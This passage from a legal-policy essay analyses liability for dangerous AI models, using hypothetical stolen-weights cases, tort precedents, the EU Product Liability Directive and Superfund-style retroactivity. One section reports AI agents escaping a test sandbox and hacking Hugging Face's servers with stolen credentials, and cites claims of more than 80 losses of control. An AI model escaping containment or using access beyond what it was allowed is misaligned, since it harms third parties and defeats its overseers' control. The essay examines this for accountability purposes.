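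NIAID instructed staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding which proposals to refer for further review, yet NIH did not refer to the department any of the three EcoHealth grants that auditors examined. The auditors did not assess whether those decisions were scientifically correct, but they found that NIH had missed chances to oversee the research better.

Defenders of the research answer that ignorance is also dangerous. NIH acknowledged that work on enhanced pathogens is inherently risky, but thought the risk of being unprepared for the next pandemic was also high. The Boston experiment is a good example of what a ban could prevent scientists from learning. Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?* quotes the virologist David Ho, who thought the work valuable because it suggested that the virus's deadliness might lie outside the spike protein. He also worried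 about a more harmful virus with Omicron's ability to evade antibodies. The scientists learned something because their prediction was wrong, and a rule that allowed only experiments with safe, predictable results would exclude many informative ones.

Much depends on whether safer methods, such as testing a harmless virus that carries only the spike, could have answered the same questions, and on how often laboratories have accidents. The four cases don't settle either point. None of the experiments is known to have caused an outbreak, but four are far too few to estimate a small risk of a very large disaster.

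A stop condition is a reasonable compromise for work whose likely results are mild, because it lets the experiment begin without requiring critics to trust the researchers' forecast. EcoHealth proposed one itself, and most of the later problems came from vague wording and poor supervision. Stop conditions suit the ferret studies less well, since stopping at the first sign of airborne spread would have ended the work as soon as it produced the result it sought.

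### A stop condition for Heron

Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that, under the 2026 policy, the White House science office will convene a group to monitor where biology and AI meet. The ban does not cover designing a dangerous virus purely on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once somebody proposes to make the virus in a laboratory, and it does not regulate the AI model that helped design it.

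Heron's developer could apply the same stop condition to the model. Before training begins on January 4, it could promise to test a checkpoint every two weeks, with 20 attempts at a specified attack and a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt. If three attempts succeeded, it would stop training, isolate the weights and notify the regulator within 24 hours. A model with a true success rate of 30% would trigger this rule in 96% of tests. At a true rate of 10%, only about a third of tests would trigger it, so the developer would need more attempts per test to catch a borderline case.

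If the test in week ten detected the ability, the developer would isolate the weights in mid-March, two months before the theft. The regulator should receive the full logs of every attempt, and contracts with outside testers should guarantee it access to the testers' logs. Otherwise, the regulator could end up arguing about an experiment whose records it could not get, as NIH did.

A tenfold rise would be a poor trigger for AI because a success rate can't exceed 100%. A model that starts at 20% can improve only fivefold, however dangerous it becomes. The trigger would still have caught the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's Firefox test. A relative limit makes sense in a laboratory because viral growth can rise by many factors of ten, but the condition for Heron should be a fixed success rate.

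The "reasonably anticipated" test transfers even less well to AI. Most biologists are not trying to make a pathogen more dangerous, so the test picks out only a few worrying projects. AI developers train each new frontier model to be more capable than the last, and dangerous skills such as finding software flaws improve along with the useful ones. An honest developer would nearly always have to say that a training run might produce a more dangerous model.

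Grant conditions would not apply to the largest AI developers either, because these companies pay for training with their own and investors' money. The government could put similar terms in its contracts to buy AI services, but a company could decline the contract. A stop condition that binds all these developers would require a statute.

Publishing a test result is also less of a problem than publishing the ferret studies was. Readers of the Dutch paper learned which mutations to make. The news that Heron succeeded in 3 of 20 attacks may encourage rivals by showing that such a model is possible, but they can't build one from the score.

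## Liability for training done before the danger was known

US officials could bar EcoHealth from federal funding, but they had no victim to compensate, since no known outbreak came from its hybrid viruses. If a dangerous AI model causes harm, the victims can sue the developer for damages. The developer will probably argue that when it trained the model, it did not know the model would be dangerous.

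Suppose a company trains Bittern, another imaginary model, in January 2027. In March, an intruder copies a checkpoint that can already build cyberattacks unaided, although nobody yet knows it has this ability. Testers discover the ability in May, and the company then searches its logs and finds the March theft. It tells nobody and leaves the finished weights where they are, because the launch team needs them. In June, a second intruder copies the finished weights. In September, somebody uses one of the stolen copies to shut down a hospital's network. A patient dies, and the hospital spends $4 million on repairs.

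The patient's family and the hospital could blame the developer for training Bittern, for storing the March checkpoint badly, for keeping quiet after May, or for leaving the weights exposed in June.

### Negligence before and after the discovery

In a negligence case, the claimants have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates. Courts judge breach by what a reasonable developer would have known at the time. The English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) concerned two men paralysed by a spinal anaesthetic in 1947. Disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks, a danger that doctors generally learned about only in 1951. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at "the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", and the court found no negligence.

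Bittern's developer is in a weaker position than the hospital in *Roe*, because it would have thought the danger unlikely rather than never having thought of it. Ignoring an unlikely danger can still be careless if a precaution is cheap. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this in 1947 as a formula, under which a defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution when

$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of that harm.

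Suppose offline storage for idle checkpoints costs $2 million, the existing storage has a 3% chance of theft before the first tests, and the theft of a dangerous model causes $2 billion in damage on average. If the developer thought in January that Bittern had a 5% chance of becoming dangerous by spring, the expected damage was $3 million, and it should have paid for offline storage. If it reasonably thought the chance was 2%, the expected damage was $1.2 million, and it had no such duty. After the discovery in May, the danger is certain, so another 3% chance of theft means $60 million in expected damage. A plaintiff would therefore find it much easier to win a case over the June theft than over the March one.

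Courts rarely have figures this clear. They also tend to ask whether a defendant took enough precautions rather than whether it should have engaged in the activity at all, so the claimants would do better to challenge the storage than the decision to train Bittern.

The developer will argue that the thieves and the attackers caused the harm. People don't generally have to protect strangers from criminals, but they may have to if they leave something dangerous within a criminal's reach. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), California's Supreme Court held that a driver who had left her keys in her car owed no duty to a person whom the thief injured. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, it decided the opposite about an unlocked bulldozer that three drunk young men had started and couldn't stop. The court stressed how much damage a bulldozer can do in the wrong hands. Until May, Bittern's developer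 could claim that it didn't know its model was dangerous enough to be treated like the bulldozer.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. It proposes applying the same principle to AI companies, even when other people misuse their models. But nuclear liability rests largely on special statutes, so the comparison works better as an argument for a new law than as a prediction of what a court would decide today.

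A crime doesn't necessarily break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The claimants still have to show that better security would probably have prevented the theft. With the invented figures used for Heron, isolating the weights would have cut the chance of theft over 90 days from 2.6% to 0.6%. Isolation would therefore have prevented about 77% of thefts, which meets the civil standard of more likely than not. A measure that cut the chance only to 1.5% would have prevented 42% of thefts, so the claim would probably fail.

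The claimants may also have to prove which copy the attackers used. If the attackers were equally likely to have used either copy, and only the June storage was careless, the claimants haven't shown that carelessness killed the patient. The developer might also argue that the attackers could have done the same thing with a model anyone can download. This would be a good defence if true, but it implies that Bittern was not especially dangerous, and the developer's own testers had concluded that it was.

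Courts clearly compensate for death, but whether they would compensate for the other losses is less certain. In 2019, California's Supreme Court denied compensation to businesses that had lost income during the Aliso Canyon gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. Under that rule, the café across the street couldn't recover its lost sales from Bittern's developer. The hospital's claim would depend partly on whether a court regarded a disabled network as damaged property.

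### Forecasts and policies as evidence

In the storage example, the outcome of the case depended on a small change in the January forecast, so lawyers would look for what the developer had written about Bittern before training it.

A developer can't escape liability by showing that its rivals were equally careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the owner was still negligent because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo the tug lost. They argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force because courts can use them to decide what reasonable practice is. Courts can use a company's own policy similarly. If Bittern's developer had promised offline storage for dangerous models, it would struggle to claim that such storage was impractical.

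Executives' public warnings are weaker evidence. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups cite Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's 2025 suggestion of a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes. These remarks show that the companies take the general danger seriously, but not that anyone should have expected a particular checkpoint to be able to attack a hospital by March. An internal estimate that the next model had a 30% chance of reaching a cyber threshold would help a claimant far more, as would the forecasts of the next risk tier that signatories of the EU's Code must write.

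This could discourage companies from making honest forecasts. Keeping the forecasts unpublished wouldn't help much, since a claimant can usually demand internal documents. Making no forecast would also be risky, because a court could find that a reasonable developer would have made one.

Security upgrades can also become evidence. US courts generally don't let claimants use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, partly so that defendants aren't afraid to make repairs. But if Bittern's developer had upgraded its storage in May, before anyone was hurt, a claimant could argue that the rule doesn't apply. Legislators could remove the doubt by protecting upgrades that follow a finding.

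### Strict liability and the spilled solvent

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm even if it was careful. But English judges have decided that what the defendant knew can still matter, so a court might still consider what the developer knew in January.

Until 1976, workers at Eastern Counties Leather, a tannery near Cambridge, regularly spilled small amounts of a degreasing solvent. It seeped through the floor into the chalk and travelled 1.3 miles to a borehole that Cambridge Water had bought to supply homes. After Europe set a standard for such chemicals in drinking water, tests in 1983 found the solvent, and Cambridge Water had to replace the borehole at a cost of about £1 million. The trial judge found that a reasonable supervisor in 1976 would not have foreseen pollution of the water, and at most would have worried that fumes from a large spill might overcome somebody.

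Cambridge Water relied on *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century case that makes people strictly liable when something dangerous escapes from their land. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), the House of Lords agreed that the rule covered storing the solvent, but rejected the claim because a defendant is liable only for a type of damage that was foreseeable. Liability is strict only in that a defendant who took every care to prevent the escape is still liable for foreseeable types of damage. Lord Goff, who gave the leading speech, thought Parliament was better placed than judges to create wider liability for dangerous industries.

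This helps AI developers less than it helped the tannery, which had no reason to think that the solvent could reach the water at all. By 2027, developers had been publishing policies about AI-enabled cyberattacks for years, so the type of damage was foreseeable even if its arrival in March was not. Bittern's developer would have to argue that the damage must have been foreseeable from this particular model, which is a much narrower reading of foreseeability.

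The *Rylands* rule would fit Bittern poorly. It protects interests in land, so the patient's family couldn't use it, and a defendant can often avoid liability if a stranger caused the escape. American law on abnormally dangerous activities is more promising. Under the Restatement of Torts, an unofficial summary that many courts follow, the test is whether an activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. Blasting is a standard example. Frontier training is uncommon, since only a few companies do it. It is harder to say whether it stays highly dangerous despite reasonable care, because there is no consensus on how well careful storage works.

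In 1973, thieves blew up an explosives store near Anchorage to hide an earlier theft from it, damaging buildings for miles around. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), Alaska's Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the store strictly liable, reasoning that such a crime was one of the dangers of storing explosives. By that reasoning, Bittern's developer might have to pay for both thefts, however good its security was. But the explosives were known to be dangerous, and the thieves set them off where they were stored. A court would have to extend the precedent to a file that nobody thought dangerous in March and that an attacker used somewhere else six months later.

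### Duties that begin with the discovery

The solvent was still seeping from under the tannery when the case reached court, and by then the danger was known. Cambridge Water argued that the tannery should at least pay for the pollution that came after the harm became foreseeable. The House of Lords rejected this argument because the solvent had passed beyond the tannery's control.

The law treats a danger differently if the defendant still controls it. In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1966), lightning set fire to a tree on an Australian landowner's property. He cut it down but left it to burn out, and when the wind rose the fire spread to his neighbours. He was liable even though he hadn't started the fire, because he knew about it and could easily have put it out. From May, the developer is in a similar position with the weights on its servers. The copy stolen in March is more like the solvent,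 since the developer can't get it back.

The developer can still warn people about the stolen copy. Under the Restatement, someone who learns that an earlier act created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent that harm, even if they had no reason to expect the risk when they acted. Not all American courts apply this rule, but it fits an unexpected threshold crossing almost exactly. Under it, the developer's duty begins in May even if the January training was blameless.

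It's less clear whom the developer should warn. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient threatens. In November 2026, OpenAI argued that it should not have to meet the same standard in suits over one of the deadliest mass shootings in Canadian history (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A week later, it asked a Florida court to dismiss suits over another shooting, saying that established law does not recognise such claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

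A duty based on *Tarasoff* would fit badly because Bittern's developer knows neither the thief nor the target. The developer's creation of the risk would be a better basis for a duty, which it could meet by alerting cybersecurity agencies, hospital associations and the makers of vulnerable software. The claimants would then have to prove that the hospital would have acted on the warning. If the attack used a previously unknown flaw, even a prompt warning might not have helped.

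If Bittern had already been on sale in May, its customers would have needed a warning too, and perhaps a recall. British Leyland learned in the 1970s that wheels were coming off one of its car models. It told its dealers but not the owners, and in *Walton v British Leyland* (1978) an English court held it liable to a woman injured in a later accident. American courts are more cautious about requiring recalls when no statute does, though a California jury can find that a reasonable manufacturer would have issued one. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can recall it in minutes by switching it off. In any case, each sale after May is a new act by a company that knows about the danger, so it can't defend the sale by citing what it didn't know in January.

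If American law applied, the claims would probably turn out roughly as follows.

| What the developer did | Negligence | Strict liability, if a court extends it to frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Bittern in January | Probably not liable | Liable if harm follows from the dangerous activity |
| Stored the checkpoint stolen in March | Depends on the forecast and the cost of better storage | Liable, if the type of harm was foreseeable |
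| Gave no warning after May | Liable where courts accept the duty, if a warning would have prevented the attack | Liable anyway for the theft |
| Left the weights exposed in June | Very probably liable | Liable |

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

In Europe, injured people can sometimes claim compensation without proving carelessness. The Product Liability Directive adopted in 2024 replaces one from 1985 and explicitly includes software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Manufacturers must compensate people for harm from a defective product, meaning one that lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

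Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they can recover for death, injury, damage to their property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. The patient's family could therefore claim, but the hospital couldn't use the directive to recover its $4 million.

Manufacturers have a defence if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge made a defect undiscoverable, regardless of what the company itself knew. The defence would probably fail if another laboratory had already published a way of drawing out Bittern's ability, even if the developer had never read the paper, but it might succeed if somebody invented the method only later. Member states may deny manufacturers this defence under certain conditions.

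Under the 1985 directive, whether a defect was discoverable depended on what was known when the product was released. The new directive also takes into account what becomes known while the manufacturer still controls the product. A developer that serves Bittern from its own computers and can update it would therefore lose the defence once the defect became discoverable. It is also liable for a defect that an update introduces, or that exists because it failed to supply an update needed for safety. If the developer had published the weights and given up control, usually only what was known by then would count.

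Under the directive, a manufacturer can't reduce its liability merely because a third party's act also contributed to the damage, for example by exploiting a weakness in the product's cybersecurity. But the manufacturer is liable only if the product was defective. A model might be defective if it helps criminals because its safeguards are weak, but it might not be defective merely because it is good at finding software flaws, just as a knife isn't defective because it is sharp.

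Unreleased models mostly fall outside the directive, because a company is not liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. This would normally protect Bittern's developer against a claim over the checkpoint stolen in March. Internal use may be an exception, since putting a product into service includes its first commercial use in the EU, and manufacturers include companies that make products for their own use. If staff in Paris had worked with Bittern since April, a claimant could argue that the directive applied. Even then, storage security is arguably not a feature of the product, so a theft would not prove that Bittern was defective.

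Claims over unreleased models therefore depend mainly on national negligence law. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for such claims, but Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned it in early 2025.

### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents is the closest real case to harm from an unreleased model, and it happened without anyone stealing the model. OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several models, including an unreleased one, without the guardrails it normally puts on public versions, according to Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026). The agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment. They then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After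 the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, admitted afterwards that the company had "underestimated" how well its models could carry out real cyberattacks, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This claim of honest surprise is fairly weak. OpenAI ran the test because it didn't know how well the models could attack computers, so it had to plan for the possibility that they could do it very well. It could have been surprised by the result and still have been careless about the test environment.

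Officials began asking questions within weeks. Fifteen states demanded transparency in early August (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and Alabama issued a subpoena on August 24. In September, senators from both parties sent OpenAI questions. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that one of them, Josh Hawley, called its leaders' decisions "reckless". In October, the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each (PYMNTS, *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*). These inquiries can't compensate anyone, but they can uncover documents about what the companies knew and when.

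Hugging Face would be the obvious claimant in a negligence case. In July, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for every log of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* noted that OpenAI had agreed to neither demand and that neither was a lawsuit.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29, accusing it of unfair business practices and of breaking the state's computer access law (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST says that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Carelessness isn't enough for this part of the claim, so LASST must show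 more than that OpenAI should have known, which would be easier to prove. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 for unfair competition and public nuisance. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escapes, and he points out that it had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

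The earlier escapes are much better evidence than the warnings. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack, and that OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times. An escape helps prove that OpenAI could foresee the July attack only if the company already knew about the escape by then.

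Knowledge could matter for the nuisance claim as well. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, but only because they had actually known that it was harmful. OpenAI will probably argue for the same standard. Bonta could reply that the paint companies had only promoted a product that other people used, while OpenAI was running the agents itself.

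OpenAI can't defend itself in California by saying that the agents acted on their own. A state law signed in October 2025 bars this defense for anyone who develops, alters or uses AI, according to the Governor of California (2025). The law still allows evidence about foreseeability and causation, so a developer may argue that nobody could have expected what the model did.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This argument has some force as a point about fairness, but it could weaken OpenAI's legal defence. The tugboat case suggests that a common practice can still be careless, and it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable when every lab has identified it.

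The suits also differ from ordinary claims for compensation. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe only $200,000 in penalties, so the order matters far more to OpenAI. As of the filing, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

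### Who should pay for an honest surprise

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in 2024 that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. Developers would then pay for the risks they create even if a claimant could not identify a specific mistake. This rule is particularly useful for unexpected crossings because it does not discourage testing. Under negligence, a developer that tests Bittern in May learns something that makes it liable for the June theft. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the theft whether or not it tested, so testing does not add to its liability and may let it prevent the theft.

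Developers know that a new model may be dangerous. Under strict liability, a company that expects to pay for the harm if a model is stolen has a reason to spend more on early tests and secure storage, even when it thinks the danger is improbable. In the few cases where the danger was unforeseeable during training, strict liability only moves the loss from the victim to the developer, because no liability rule can make a company guard against something it can't imagine.

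A bigger problem is that a developer can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, but the company's own expected loss is only $50 million, so it will spend too little on prevention. Weil would have courts make up the difference by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents. If such an accident had a 10% chance of happening, it would need to cost the company an extra $4.5 billion. For an accident that did $10 million in harm, that is 450 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times. Legislators could more easily require developers to carry insurance, which Weil also supports, if insurers could price the risk.

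Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science, argued for negligence liability the same year because it focuses on the people who build AI systems and how responsibly they behave. Negligence would also spare a developer that forecast carefully, stored its weights well and was unlucky. But a court has to decide what counts as careful storage when experts disagree, and a victim has to pay for expert witnesses.

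A third group would limit liability for developers that accept outside oversight. In 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball proposed protecting developers who joined a private certification scheme from claims over their customers' misuse. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the nonprofit Fathom as the bill's source.

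The law that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 contains no such protection. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria by January 1, 2028 for approving independent organisations with expertise in AI risk. Developers don't have to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from a model, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, and failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself. So if an auditor had approved Bittern's storage in February, the developer could show the jury the audit in its defence over the March theft. The audit would hardly help with the June theft, because the auditor would have assessed storage for a model that nobody yet knew was dangerous.

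Kierans and colleagues see more promise in limits on liability. They argue that thorough documentation already reduces a responsible developer's exposure. They cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the US nuclear industry must pay after an accident, as a way to encourage companies to adopt strict safety standards. They also acknowledge that a cap doesn't limit the harm. Victims or taxpayers bear any loss above the cap, even if the operator was careless.

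The five principles in the legislation that Amodei outlined in November do not include liability. The legislation would rely on assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. There are good reasons to act before anyone is hurt, but these measures don't compensate victims if a regulator misses a danger.

The case for strict liability is strongest for stolen weights. The developer alone decides how to store them, it can insure against theft, and the hospital can do nothing to protect them. Negligence is better suited to misuse by paying customers, because they share control and a court can examine the safeguards. Developers that come forward deserve lower fines and punitive damages, but they should still pay full compensation. If Bittern's developer had reported the March theft in May and isolated the remaining weights, it might have avoided punishment, but it would still have had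 to pay the patient's family if the attackers had used the March copy.

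## When a new duty on an existing model is retroactive

A legislature that wants strict liability for stolen weights must decide whether the rule covers existing models. The same question arises for almost any duty that follows an unexpected crossing of a capability threshold, because the model already exists when the crossing is discovered and may predate the law.

Suppose a new AI law takes effect on January 1, 2028, four and a half months after Heron's launch. It contains three rules:

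- A storage rule requires anyone who holds weights above the capability threshold to protect them at SL4 from that day on.
- A liability rule makes developers pay for harm from their models, even if they trained the models before 2028 and were careful.
- A criminal rule punishes anyone who trained such a model without a licence, including in 2027.

The storage rule regulates only what Heron's developer does from 2028, so the developer can still comply with it. But the developer can't go back and train Heron differently to avoid the liability or the punishment. It might call all three rules retroactive, since each applies to a model trained in 2027. American courts would probably accept the storage rule, might accept the liability rule, and would refuse to apply the criminal rule to training in 2027.

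### The American test

In the mid-1980s, a colleague repeatedly harassed Barbara Landgraf at a plastic bag factory in Texas. A court found that the harassment had not forced her to resign, and federal law at the time gave her no damages. Congress created a right to damages in November 1991, while her appeal was pending. In 1994, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* that she couldn't use the new law.

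Under *Landgraf*, a statute is retroactive if it takes away rights that people had when they acted, increases their liability for past conduct, or adds duties to completed transactions. Courts presume that Congress didn't intend this, but the presumption is about what a statute means, so Congress can overcome it by making its intention clear in the liability rule. If the rule didn't mention older models, a court would probably apply it only to conduct after January 1, 2028.

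A law isn't retroactive merely because it upsets somebody's plans. The Court gave the example of a gambling ban that hurts a person who has already started building a casino. The storage rule puts Heron's developer in a similar position. The developer may have spent heavily on a model it can no longer use as it hoped, but it has no right to keep storing the weights under the old rules.

Agencies have less freedom than Congress to make retroactive rules. In 1988, the Court stopped the health department from using a new rule to recover money it had already paid to hospitals, because Congress had not authorised the department to make retroactive rules. If an AI regulator lowered its capability threshold in 2028, it could demand better security from then on, but it couldn't fine developers for how they had stored the same weights in 2027 unless its statute clearly allowed that.

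### When past conduct can carry a new cost

Even a clearly drafted statute must satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which bars arbitrary or irrational laws. Statutes usually pass this test easily. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court let Congress charge mine operators for the care of miners with black lung disease, including those who had stopped work before the law took effect. The operators had profited from the miners' labour, so it was rational to make them share the cost.

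However, the Court said it would hesitate to approve such liability if it were justified by deterrence or blame. A mine operator in 1976 couldn't be deterred from what it had done in 1960, and it might not have known of the danger then. Legislators should therefore justify a liability rule for existing models as a way to share losses between victims and the companies that profit from the models. If a legislator gives a speech about punishing reckless AI companies, those companies' lawyers could quote it when challenging the rule.

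Congress can also backdate a law to stop companies from escaping it while legislators debate. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. R.A. Gray* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld a charge on employers that had left shared pension plans up to five months before the law passed. An AI statute could similarly cover models released after the bill's introduction, so that developers couldn't avoid it by rushing a launch.

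The main case against retroactive costs is *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel*. Eastern had left the coal industry in 1965. A 1992 law made the company pay for the health care of more than 1,000 retired miners who had once worked for it, at an expected total cost of $50 million to $100 million. In 1998, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Eastern, but no majority agreed on why. Four justices thought the law took Eastern's property without compensation. Justice Kennedy thought it violated due process, and the four dissenters thought it was constitutional.

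The four justices in Eastern who found a taking objected that the law put a severe burden on a few companies, that those companies could not have anticipated it, and that it was far out of proportion to their past involvement. A liability rule for frontier models could also put a severe burden on a few companies, because only a few train such models and the damage from one stolen model could be enormous. But Heron's developer would have had months to adjust rather than decades, and AI companies had been publishing warnings about dangerous models for years, so it would be hard to claim that regulation was unforeseeable.

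### How Superfund works

The best-known American law that imposes liability for lawful past conduct is the Superfund statute of 1980, or CERCLA, which funds hazardous waste cleanup. The EPA can order responsible companies to clean up a site, or clean it up itself and charge them for it. Those responsible include current owners, owners at the time of the dumping, companies that arranged for disposal, and some transporters. Liability is strict, and each party may have to pay the full cost unless it can prove a reasonable way to divide the harm.

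In July 1971, a Missouri disinfectant maker had about 85 drums of chemical waste buried in a trench on a farm. The EPA learned of them from an anonymous tip in 1979, by which time the company had sold its assets. The company and its officers argued that the dumping had been neither negligent nor illegal. The Eighth Circuit rejected this defence in *United States v. Northeastern Pharmaceutical & Chemical Co* (1986). CERCLA, the 1980 law on hazardous waste cleanup, isn't expressly retroactive, but it refers to disposal in the past tense, and it could hardly clean up abandoned sites if it covered only future dumping. The court thought it rational to make the people who had created and profited from the sites pay for the cleanup.

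After *Landgraf*, a trial judge in Alabama ruled that this reasoning no longer held. The Eleventh Circuit reversed him in *USA v. Olin Corporation* (1997), finding Congress's intention clear enough. The court relied partly on a duty to report old sites, which gave current and former owners 180 days from December 11, 1980 to tell the EPA where hazardous waste was, what it contained and whether it was likely to leak. Owners who knowingly failed to report could lose their defences to liability.

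An AI law could copy that duty almost directly. By June 29, 2028, everyone who held a model above the threshold would have to report where the copies were. The duty would be prospective even though it concerned an older model, because the developer would write the report in 2028. For a dangerous model, 180 days is far too long, and the *Olin* court's reasoning would not prevent a shorter deadline.

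Another case shows how large the bills can become. Hercules made herbicides in Jacksonville, Arkansas, from 1961 to 1970, mostly Agent Orange for the US military. In 1965, it learned that dioxin, a by-product, was toxic. It changed its process to remove impurities from the product but buried some of the dioxin-rich residue on the site. In *United States of America v. Vertac Chemical Corporation* (2006), the Eighth Circuit upheld a judgment of about $119 million against Hercules. Uniroyal, which had supplied an ingredient for less than 1% of the site's herbicides, was jointly liable for $110 million. It could recover all but 2.6% from Hercules, but that right would have been worth little if Hercules had gone bankrupt.

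Both companies relied on *Eastern Enterprises*, but the court followed its own 2001 decision that CERCLA remained constitutional. Judges have also doubted whether the statute is retroactive. The Environmental Law Reporter (1987) summarises a ruling that CERCLA imposes liability for present conditions, even when they result from past acts. By that reasoning, a developer could have to pay in 2028 to secure model weights that it left on poorly protected servers in 2027. The argument is weaker for a copy stolen in 2027, because the developer no longer controls it.

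### What Superfund did to incentives

Critics point out that liability imposed in 1980 could not deter anyone from burying drums in 1971. A defender can answer that retroactive liability makes today's companies more careful about risks the law doesn't yet cover, since a later legislature might impose it again. But a company can also respond by putting risky work in a small subsidiary with few assets.

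Liability for current owners also led buyers to avoid old industrial land, because they might inherit the bill for somebody else's waste, and led some owners to leave sites idle rather than test the soil. Congress responded in 2002 by protecting certain buyers who investigate a site before buying it and then take reasonable care of it. A company that buys a failed AI developer might also prefer not to learn what is in the archive. It should receive similar protection if it tests the models promptly and secures the dangerous ones.

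The buyer of a model archive has a constitutional argument for lenient treatment. Jordan, in *Substantive Due Process Since Eastern Enterprises*, argues that *Eastern Enterprises* implicitly requires a connection between what a party did and the harm it must pay for, and that this requirement matters most for innocent landowners. The buyer did not train the archived models, although it is responsible for how it stores them after the purchase.

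Superfund also led to high legal costs. A 1992 RAND study found that insurers had spent 88% of their Superfund outlays on legal and other transaction costs, compared with 21% for a group of very large industrial companies. Waste from many companies had mixed underground over decades, so the companies fought over who had caused which damage. A frontier model usually has one developer, which should make these disputes simpler, although tracing an attack to one of several stolen copies could be as hard as tracing the waste.

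### Punishing past training

The Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, which make an act criminal or increase its punishment after somebody has done it. Since 1798, the Supreme Court has applied this ban only to criminal or penal laws. *Cleanup liability and the Constitution* explains that CERCLA therefore does not violate the ban. Justice Thomas wrote in *Eastern Enterprises* that he would be willing to reconsider this limit, but no other justice joined him.

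A legislature can't escape the ban on retroactive punishment just by calling a punishment civil, because courts also look at its purpose and effect. The Court said in *Landgraf* that retroactive punitive damages would raise a serious constitutional question. A later law that imposed a large fine for storing model weights badly in 2027, when no rule required better storage, would raise much the same question. Legislators also can't single out a developer by name and punish it without a trial.

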